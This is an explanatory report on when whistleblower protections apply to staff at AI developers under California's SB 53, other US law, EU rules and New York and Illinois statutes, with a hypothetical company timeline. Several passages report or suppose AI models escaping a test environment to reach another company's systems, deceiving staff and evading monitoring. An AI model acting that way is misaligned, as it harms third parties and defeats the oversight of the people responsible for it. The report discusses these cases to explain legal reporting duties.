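# Whistleblower protections at AI developers: when they take effect and how staff are told of them

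## Whistleblowing and the stages before an AI model is deployed

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through their work to someone able to act on it. Staff who build and test an artificial intelligence (AI) model may see a danger in it months before anyone outside the company can use it. A tester who finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a toxin, and who tells the company's board or a government agency, is a whistleblower. Most whistleblower law centres on a simpler case, in which an employee notices that the employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. A company may develop a dangerous model without breaking any law, and the model may not yet have harmed anyone.

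### Terms

Internal reporting means raising a concern with someone inside the company, such as a manager, a designated officer, a hotline or the board. For example, an engineer might tell the head of safety that her team skipped a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. External reporting means raising the concern with someone outside the company, such as a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a 2024 case involving staff and former staff of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Their lawyers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and argued that the company's nondisclosure agreements broke securities rules.

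Retaliation is harm that an employer does to a worker because of a report, from dismissal and lost equity to exclusion from meetings. For example, a company retaliates if it drops an engineer from launch meetings because she objected to a test result. The main difficulty in practice is establishing that the report was the reason for the harm. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders have little way to tell which account is true.

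A protected disclosure is a report whose content, author and recipient all meet the conditions for protection against retaliation. For example, an engineer in California makes a protected disclosure if she tells her manager that their AI company has broken a state regulation and has reasonable cause to believe it. Posting the same facts on social media would probably not qualify.

### What employees can see before deployment

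Deployment means making a model available for people outside the company to use. Giving them access mainly for development or evaluation does not count. Five stages come before deployment, and they overlap, since staff test a model while it is still training and may begin to use it before they finish the tests.

During planning, the developer decides how much computing power and data to use for the model, which safety tests it has to pass and when it should go on sale. An employee in those meetings can see, for example, that the launch date leaves two weeks for tests that need six. Outsiders may not know that the project exists. During training, which can last weeks or months, the developer adjusts the model using very large amounts of data, and staff save and test copies of it. They know what went into the data and can notice when a skill, such as finding flaws in software, appears earlier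 than forecast.

Evidence of danger is most likely to surface during internal testing. Staff try to get the model to help with harmful tasks, try to break its safeguards, and watch what it does when given tools. They see the raw results, including failed runs, and hear the arguments over whether a score crosses the company's own threshold for danger. Outsiders get whatever summary the company chooses to publish, often only at release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, lists pre-deployment testing among the areas where the public lacks information, along with safety and security practices and data acquisition.

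Testing alone can also cause harm outside the company. In July 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who spotted the risk beforehand and told a government body.

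Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, such as to write code or run experiments. An employee can see which systems the model has access to, what it does in them and which incidents the company has logged. People outside the company may not know that the model is in use, and the company may use it only internally for months or never release it.

Some developers then give outside evaluators access to the model. The evaluators can learn a good deal, but only about the version they receive and only while they have it. An employee knows whether a stronger version exists, what the company withheld and what it did with the findings. Government access has similar limits. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to develop a voluntary framework through which developers can give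 the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Once a model is deployed, employees have less of an information advantage over outsiders, because customers, academics and rivals can test it themselves. These outsiders still cannot see how the company tested the model or who objected.

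### The default position in the United States

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead passed laws for particular industries and subjects, and the Institute for Law & AI gives railways, food companies and workplace safety complaints as examples. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) cites the railway statute, which protects workers who report a hazardous safety or security condition in good faith, even if no one has broken a rule. No equivalent statute protects an engineer who reports a hazardous AI model. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but it applies only to federal employees. A bill for AI workers, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has been before Congress since May 2025 and was still pending in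 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

State law gives whistleblowers some protection. Judges in many states have held that an employer may not fire a worker for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy, and whistleblowing often qualifies. But even with a lawyer's help, a worker can seldom predict how a court will apply that doctrine to her case. State statutes give more certainty, though most cover only reports of lawbreaking. New York and Illinois are exceptions, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only one. The Illinois statute, which Bullock and Arnold quote, also covers reports based on a good-faith belief that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety.

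California's law matters most because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code (2026) bars an employer from adopting any rule that prevents employees from reporting certain information, and from retaliating against those who report it. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. She may report it to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She is protected even if reporting is part of her job, as it usually is for safety testers. An employer who breaks the section owes damages and a civil penalty of $10,000. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide for employers, notes that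 a 2020 change allows employees who win to recover their lawyers' fees as well.

Section 1102.5 covers reports of a "violation", which leaves a gap for workers who believe a model is dangerous when the company has broken no law or regulation. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company whose internal tests show that a model can, after a little work to get round its safeguards, give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company deploys the model anyway and a tester tells the government, section 1102.5 does not apply to her unless the company has broken some law or regulation. The gap is probably wider before release, because fewer rules govern a model that no customer can use. California does recognise one category of lawful danger, unsafe working conditions and practices, which a staff notice from California State University, Dominguez Hills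 (CSUDH) lists among the matters that an employee may report. A model that endangers the public would not normally fall into that category. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has covered part of the gap for certain employees of the companies that train the largest models.

Secrecy law also distinguishes lawful from unlawful conduct. Section 1102.5 has had an exception for trade secret information since at least 2014. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person who discloses a trade secret is immune if she does so in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not cover disclosing test results that show a danger when no violation of law is suspected.

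### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Few people outside employment law took an interest in whistleblower protections at AI developers until May 2024, when the news site Vox published the terms that OpenAI put to departing staff. According to the report, as quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was likely worth millions of dollars. Nondisclosure agreements, which protect confidential information, are common in the technology industry, but OpenAI's non-disparagement clause would also have covered criticism based entirely on public facts.

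Business Insider, summarising Vox's reporting, said that the language had been standard since 2019 and that some departing employees had seven days to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee by then working for its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman in an April 2025 court declaration of lying to staff about how much he knew.

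OpenAI backed down within a week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes its message telling former employees that the company "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". OpenAI also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where those terms bound both sides, and promised to remove the language from future exit papers. It made these decisions under press coverage, and they set no precedent for other developers. American courts give great weight to freedom of contract. They sometimes refuse to enforce a secrecy agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee who can't be sure a court will do so may well stay silent.

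Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, had refused to sign before any of this became public. TIME reported that when he resigned in 2024, he put about $2 million in equity at risk to keep what he called his "freedom to speak up". OpenAI says it cancelled nobody's vested units, which would mean he kept his equity. But he refused without knowing whether he would keep it, and confidentiality obligations still bound him afterwards.

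Pay can discourage staff from leaving even without an exit agreement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, gave up equity that would have vested two months later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Kokotajlo, by contrast, had risked equity he had already earned.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that current and former employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while government oversight is weak. Confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking to anyone except the companies that might be failing to deal with the problem. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help, they wrote, because these "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks they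 feared were not yet subject to regulation. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by hindering a vested economic benefit;
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
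3. to support open criticism, so that staff may also raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the most contentious. The signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists, but claimed the freedom to go to the public until then. Companies and the public both have a serious objection to a broad right to disclose publicly. The Institute for Law & AI warns that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it.

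The signatures were themselves some evidence of the fear the letter described. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four who still worked there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sceptical about the substance of the whistleblowers' charges. Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. He said some staff thought that Microsoft had put a newer GPT-4 into its Bing search engine before testing it properly, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that the agreements staff had signed might explain why the charges were so thin. The complaint is also hard for outsiders to check, because Bing users could judge its answers but had no way to find out which tests had been done before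 the release.

The signatories wrote of "risk-related concerns" in general and did not tie their requests to any stage of a model's development or use. Legislators have to be more exact about whether protection begins when training starts, when a test first shows a danger, when staff start using the model inside the company, or only when customers can use it. They also have to consider how staff will learn that they are protected. The Institute for Law & AI expects that even an employee already covered by California law might be more willing to come forward after seeing a news item about a clearer statute. If so, part of a law's effect depends on who has heard of it.

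## What it means for a protection to take effect

The day a law comes into force is only one of the dates that matter to a tester who wants to report a dangerous model. On that day the law may not yet apply to her employer, or it may protect only colleagues who do other jobs. "Take effect" can refer to any of five events:

1. The law comes into force, and courts and agencies can apply it.
2. The developer becomes subject to the law, for example by starting a training run above a certain size.
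3. The worker becomes a protected person, for example by moving to the company's safety team.
4. The reporting channel opens, so that she has a set route for her concern and someone has to answer it.
5. The danger or breach becomes reportable. Nobody can report a company for failing to publish a document before the document is due.

These events can happen years apart. SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) has been in force since the start of 2026. A company that first trains a large enough model in 2027 has no duties under the law until then, and its staff may have no anonymous channel until 2028 or later.

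### When the law reaches a developer and its staff

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26*. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January unless they carry an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 has no later start date of its own.

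The Act applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained a frontier model or has "initiated the training" of one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). A developer is covered as soon as it begins training a model with the intention of reaching that threshold.

A company whose chips together perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second needs 5 million seconds, or about 58 days, to reach 10^26 operations. Because the Act counts the company's intention to reach that total, staff have its protection from the first day of the training run. If the Act counted only completed operations, they would work without protection for nearly two months, during which the first signs of a dangerous skill may appear.

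Planning a training run does not make a company a frontier developer. An engineer who warns in January that a run due to start in March leaves too little time for safety tests does not yet work for a frontier developer, unless the company has trained a model of that size before. The Act does not define "initiated." Developers often test settings on small models before they train a large one, and those tests probably don't count as initiating the large model's training, since they train different models.

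A company can also cross the threshold without starting a new model, because the total includes fine-tuning and other later training. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and later adds 3 × 10^25 reaches 1.1 × 10^26. It becomes a frontier developer by the time the total passes 10^26, and arguably as soon as it begins the extra training, if it plans to reach that total.

Employees may find it hard to tell whether any of this has happened, since a company's computing plans are usually secret. Under the Act, California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first yearly recommendations on whether to update these definitions. The department must consider whether a company can know before training that the Act will apply to it and whether outsiders can check, but it need not consider whether the company's own staff can tell.

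Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are frontier developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. For example, a frontier developer's revenue in 2027 determines whether it counts as large in 2028. A takeover might change a small developer's status mid-year, because it would probably have to count its new parent's revenue for the year before. A company that has trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer indefinitely, but it can stop being a large one after a year of lower revenue.

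The enacted Act's ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the bill as aimed at developers that use extraordinary computing power and have over $500 million in annual revenue, which is accurate for most of the transparency duties but not for the ban.

The date a worker's protection starts depends on her job. The ban protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who moves from building data centres to testing models for dangerous skills probably becomes a covered employee that day, and may stop being one if she moves back. Contractors never qualify. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended in November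 2026 that the state extend the protections to contractors and former employees.

### Which dangers count before deployment

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk may come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a report may concern an unreleased model.

For example, a tester may find that a partly trained model breaks into other computer systems when unsupervised. A finished but unreleased model may be able to guide someone through making a nerve agent, while the company stores it on a server that an intruder could reach. Or staff may notice that a model the company uses to run its own systems is evading their control. A report of any of these does not have to wait for a release, but it must also meet the Act's high threshold of harm.

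Deployment under SB 53 also includes letting a third party modify or copy a model, or combine it with other software. It excludes internal use, which involves no third party, and access for evaluation. A preview for a few selected customers is harder to classify. The company can argue that it has not deployed the model if those customers are mainly testing it for faults, but it probably has deployed it if they use it for their own business.

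SB 53's whistleblower protections are in its labour chapter, which concerns "foundation models", while its transparency chapter, which covers what developers must publish and report to the state, concerns "frontier models". A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks, with no minimum amount of computing power. A frontier model is a foundation model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

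The wider term helps an employee who reports a danger during training. Her employer might otherwise argue that a half-trained model is not yet a frontier model because it has not used enough computing power. The wider term also covers smaller models. Suppose a frontier developer builds a model with 10^25 operations, far below the threshold, and a tester finds that it gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. She may report the danger, but if the model later causes an incident, the company has no duty to report it, because the Act only encourages developers to report incidents involving models that are not frontier models.

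Her employer must still be a frontier developer, a term both chapters define in the same way. A company whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train is outside the Act, however dangerous the model. If the company then starts a training run that will exceed 10^26 operations, its staff can report dangers from its older models too. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

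### Duties that depend on deployment and duties that do not

An employee who wants to report a breach, as opposed to a danger, needs to know when each duty begins. These are the main duties in SB 53:

| Duty | Who owes it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Not to silence or retaliate against covered employees who make protected reports | Every frontier developer | From the start of its first qualifying training run |
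| To tell covered employees their rights | Every frontier developer | From the start of its first qualifying training run |
| To report critical safety incidents to the authorities | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| To publish a transparency report | Every frontier developer | By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model |
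| To include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments in that report | Large frontier developers | By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model |
| To publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | As soon as it counts as large |
| To send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months by default |
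| To provide an anonymous internal channel | Large frontier developers | As soon as it counts as large |

The transparency report requirement applies only to deployed models. A company that trains a frontier model and uses it for two years to write code and run experiments, but never makes it available to customers, does not have to produce a report for it.

The summaries of risk from internal use partly fill that gap. They go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which has opened an online portal for them. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, a large developer may replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" that it communicates in writing. To tell whether a summary is late, an employee would need to know which schedule her company chose and what it has sent. Few people are likely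 to know either, because the Act exempts the summaries from public records requests and restricts access within Cal OES to staff who need it.

The portal also accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public. An employee could use it, but SB 53 does not protect a report to the office that describes a danger but no breach of the law, because the office is not on the act's list of recipients for such reports. If her report discloses a breach of the law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects it.

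Section 1102.5 matters most to employees SB 53 does not cover. A software engineer with no responsibility for safety incidents has no protection under SB 53 for reporting a danger, but section 1102.5 protects her if she reports a violation of the Act, as it does for any other violation of state law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists as examples a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, a failure to report a critical safety incident, a missing transparency report, and a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. Her protection therefore begins only when the company breaks a duty. At a developer below the revenue threshold, most of the dated duties concern incidents or deployment, so she may have nothing to report until release.

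Incidents rarely help her before then, because most kinds count only after serious harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, and it is doubtful that the attack met the current definition. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that one proposal under the governor's September 2026 order was to widen the definition to include such loss-of-control incidents.

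A developer can break other laws before deployment. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack under unfair-competition and nuisance law. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models and then, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. If the state wins, an employee elsewhere who sees similar testing would have a much better basis for believing it is unlawful. Section 1102.5 would then protect her report whatever her job, and long before any release.

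New duties during training would have a similar effect. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations for independent safety testing and verification through training, development and deployment. These proposals are not yet binding. If they become law, a company that skips a required test halfway through training would commit a violation at that point, and any of its employees could report it.

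### An invented company, from first training run to release

A hypothetical California company has revenue of $300 million in 2026 and has never trained a model above the threshold. It starts its first qualifying run on 1 March 2027, uses the model internally in June, gives outside evaluators access in July and deploys it in September.

In February 2027, SB 53 has been in force for more than a year, but it does not protect a tester who tells her manager that the planned run is dangerous, because the company is not a frontier developer. Section 1102.5 protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking another law or regulation.

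When the company becomes a frontier developer on 1 March, it may no longer retaliate against covered employees for protected reports, and it must give them notice of their rights. It may not enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, even if a tester signed the agreement years before. The tester can now report a catastrophic danger from the training run to her manager, a covered colleague with authority to investigate it, the state Attorney General or a federal authority. The company does not have to provide an anonymous internal channel, but she can call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

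The Act does not settle whether she is protected if she gave her warning in February and the company dismisses her for it in April, having become a frontier developer in between. She could argue that the ban on retaliation applies to the dismissal, and the company could reply that her report was not a protected disclosure when she made it. Her position would be stronger if she repeated the warning after 1 March and before the company decided to dismiss her.

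If the company's chips run at the speed in the earlier example, the model passes 10^26 operations on about 28 April. On a strict reading, it becomes a frontier model only then, and the duty to report critical safety incidents involving it begins at the same time. The tester's right to report a danger is the same before and after that date, because the labour chapter has no computing threshold.

When internal use begins in June, the company does not have to send the state summaries of the risk, because it is not a large frontier developer, but it does have to report incidents. Suppose that on 10 June staff discover that the model has deceived them to evade monitoring, in a way that meets the Act's definition. The company has until 25 June to tell Cal OES. If it does not, any employee may report the breach from 26 June. A covered employee may report the danger itself before the deadline, as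 soon as she has reasonable cause to believe that it meets the statutory test. CalMatters reports that Newsom's panel recommended cutting the 15 days to 48 hours, which would move the company's deadline to about 12 June.

The company takes on no new duty to publish anything when evaluators arrive in July, because giving them access for evaluation is not deployment. SB 53 does not protect the evaluators, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, but the company's covered employees keep their protection. One of those employees might learn that the company gave the evaluators a weaker version of the model. Supplying a weaker version does not in itself breach SB 53, but it could become a breach if the company then makes a materially misleading public claim about catastrophic risk from the model.

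In September the company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model. Because the company is not a large developer, the report needs only basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use, and need not mention catastrophic risk. An employee who learns in August that the company does not plan to publish a report probably has no violation to disclose yet, but she will have one on the day of release if no report has been published. The Act's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. The employee would therefore be protected for disclosing the violation even though the company could not be fined for it under the Act.

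If the company's revenue for 2027 exceeds $500 million, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. The Act sets no grace period, so from that day the company needs a published safety framework and an anonymous internal channel. By then, ten months will have passed since training began and more than three since release. By default, the company would send the state its first summary of risk from internal use by about the end of March, about nine months after that use started. If its 2027 revenue is only $450 million, none of these duties applies in 2028.

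A company that earned $600 million in 2026 would have had less time to set up the channel. It would have become a frontier developer and a large frontier developer on the same day, and would have needed the channel on 1 March 2027.

### Which companies the law covers now

SB 53 does not require developers to register or the state to publish a list of them. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count was a minimum, because a company can become a frontier developer by starting a training run it has not announced. It is also now out of date, since other companies have had most of a year to start such runs. On 1 January 2027, revenue for 2026 replaces revenue for 2025 in determining which developers count as large.

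Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI. That estimate is hard to rely on because it contradicts the article's own statement that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold. The article also seems to treat revenue above $500 million as enough on its own to bring a company under the Act. But a company with that revenue and no qualifying training run is not a frontier developer, so its employees cannot use the protections in SB 53.

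Public discussion now assumes a wider group than the January count. CalMatters, for example, names both Anthropic and OpenAI as the kind of company that would be subject to a proposed state power to shut down dangerous systems. That is reasonable evidence of whom officials have in mind, but it does not establish that a particular company has met the legal test. OpenAI's position is the clearest, since it appears in both counts. An employee of another developer would need to find out whether her employer has started a training run above the threshold. If the company's published safety framework cites SB 53, that would be a good sign that it considers itself a large frontier developer.

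The range of companies covered may also change. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies should be subject to such policies among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law. According to an article in the National Law Review, the definitions are expected to expand over time, and companies should keep checking whether they meet them. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to adopt. Legislators can propose new bills from 7 December 2026. On the usual timetable that Moses describes, a bill passed in 2027 without an urgency clause would take effect in January 2028, months after the invented company had released its model.

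## When protection starts in the European Union, New York, Illinois and proposed federal law

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's SB 53. Both copy most of SB 53's definitions, but only the Illinois law protects whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would cover the whole country.

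| Meaning of "take effect" | European Union | New York | Illinois | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law comes into force | 2 August 2026, for reports of AI Act breaches | 1 January 2027 for the RAISE Act, which has no whistleblower provision; general state law already applies | 1 January 2027 for SB 315; general state law already applies | Not passed; the text gives no start date |
| The developer becomes subject to it | When it uses, or expects to use, over 10^25 operations to train a model for the EU market | RAISE Act: when it starts training a model meant to exceed 10^26 operations | SB 315: when it starts training a model above 10^26 operations | When it pays anyone for work, whatever the size of its models |
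| The worker becomes a protected person | When she starts work under a contract governed by EU law | When she becomes an employee, under general state law | When she takes on a safety role, under SB 315; when she becomes an employee, under general state law | When she becomes an employee or contractor, and still after she leaves |
| The reporting channel opens | November 2025 (AI Office tool) | 2026 (Attorney General's portal) | 1 January 2027 (anonymous internal channel at large developers) | No new channel |
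| The danger or breach becomes reportable | When a breach has happened or is very likely | When the company breaks a law; general state law also covers some dangers | When a danger arises or the company breaks a law, at any stage | When the company breaks federal law, fails to respond properly to a danger, or leaves advanced AI open to theft, at any stage |

### European Union

The AI Act states that the EU's existing Whistleblower Directive (Directive 2019/1937) applies to it, rather than creating a new ban on retaliation, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* explains. The directive forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law through the proper channels, in fields such as financial services and environmental protection. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, it covers contractors and suppliers as well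 as employees, so it may also protect outside evaluators, whom SB 53 leaves out.

Developers of the largest models had to comply with their duties under the AI Act from 2 August 2025, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Protection for reporting a breach of those duties followed a year later. The National Law Review reported that the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems in July 2026, but it does not seem to have moved the whistleblower date. METR's comparison of the laws, updated on 28 July, mentions no delay, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement of the Act started on 2 August. This evidence is indirect, since neither source gives the whistleblower date.

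A directive works through national law, so a tester in Paris would bring her claim under the French statute that implements it. The Future of Life Institute warns that some countries may be late in extending their statutes to the AI Act. If a country's statute lists the EU laws it covers but does not yet include the AI Act, an employer there could argue that a whistleblower has no claim.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025, more than eight months before the protection began. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, anyone with a professional connection to such a developer can use it to report anonymously and in any EU language. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office promises to acknowledge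 a report within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. A tester who reported on 1 December 2025 could have expected an answer by the beginning of March 2026, five months before the directive covered her.

In those months her main safeguard was the AI Office's promise of confidentiality. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the EU's warning that protection against retaliation would not cover such reports until 2 August 2026. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a report, but it does little for a tester who describes a result that only four people have seen. If the AI Office asked the company about that result, her managers could guess who had reported it. They could dismiss her, and she would have had no claim under the directive for reporting a breach of the AI Act.

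She might have had a different claim under existing EU whistleblowing rules on product safety. Karl Koch, one of Sayidali's co-authors and the founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), argues in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* that these rules may already cover some concerns about AI. Such a claim would probably have been weakest before release, because product-safety rules mostly concern goods on the market.

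Whistleblowers who reported early were also less likely to see the AI Office act. Until August 2026, the office could receive information and discuss compliance with developers, but it had no formal powers to investigate them or enforce their duties, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office still prefers to start with such discussions.

A tester who reported in March 2026 and lost her job in September is in the same uncertain position as a Californian who reports before SB 53 applies to her employer and loses her job afterwards. The tester would have been safer if she had repeated her report after 2 August.

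It is less clear whether a developer can break the AI Act before it places a model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which METR quotes, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Under that wording, a tester who finds that an unreleased model can help someone make a nerve agent may have no breach to report. The exclusion might not cover a model that a company uses every day to run its own systems, since that is more than research. METR reads the Act more broadly and thinks the safety duties already bind a company that expects to train a model with more than 10^25 operations and to deploy it in the EU.

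Some whistleblower reports made before a model's release should qualify for protection even on the narrow reading. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to sending the AI Office a safety report on each of their most powerful models before placing it on the market, and to informing staff of their whistleblower policy every year. The directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur" as well as those that have occurred.

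Suppose a tester learns in August that her company will release a model in September without sending the safety report. In California she would probably have to wait until the day of release, but in the EU she could go to the AI Office in August if the omission would break the Act as well as the Code.

The directive will offer little protection to most staff at the leading developers, because they work in the United States. METR and AIWI both say its protection depends on having a contract governed by EU law. A tester in San Francisco can send a report through the AI Office's tool, but if her employer retaliates, she will have to rely on American law.

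### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with ten new sections, none of which protects employees. The Act does not ban retaliation or require developers to set up an internal reporting channel or tell staff about their rights.

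The RAISE Act requires the state to create a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. An employee could use it, but the Act would not protect her if her employer found out.

In New York, an employee's protection comes from section 740 of the state's Labor Law, a whistleblower statute that applies across industries. Sayidali and colleagues note that it covers some reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. The RAISE Act leaves existing rights intact and widens the range of violations that an employee can report under section 740. From 1 January 2027, for example, a developer will break state law if it makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models.

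Some of these violations will arise sooner than in California, because New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. Staff at the invented company discovered on 10 June 2027 that the model had deceived them to evade monitoring. If the company also developed or used the model in New York, its deadline there would be 13 June. An employee in its New York office could then report a missed deadline 12 days earlier than a colleague in California.

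Staff in New York may also find it easier to learn whether the law applies to their employer. The state must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed the disclosure statement the Act requires, and Illinois must do the same. Smaller frontier developers will not appear on either list.

In 2026, before the RAISE Act came into force, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an industry-wide alert encouraging workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. According to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq, she cited the RAISE Act, New York's SHIELD Act on data security, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and her office's general civil powers.

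The alert gives workers a confidential way to reach an official who can sue their employer. It does not change the law on retaliation, so a worker who uses the portal depends on section 740 for protection if her employer identifies her. Existing laws also cover some dangers better than others. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers hacking, so it might apply if a model broke into another company's systems during testing. It would not obviously apply to a model that can explain how to make a toxin but has never left the developer's servers.

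### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. The Act protects covered employees in nearly the same terms as SB 53. From 1 January 2027, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act.

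Covered employees in Illinois, unlike those in California, may also report a danger to the state's emergency management agency, which receives the companies' incident reports.

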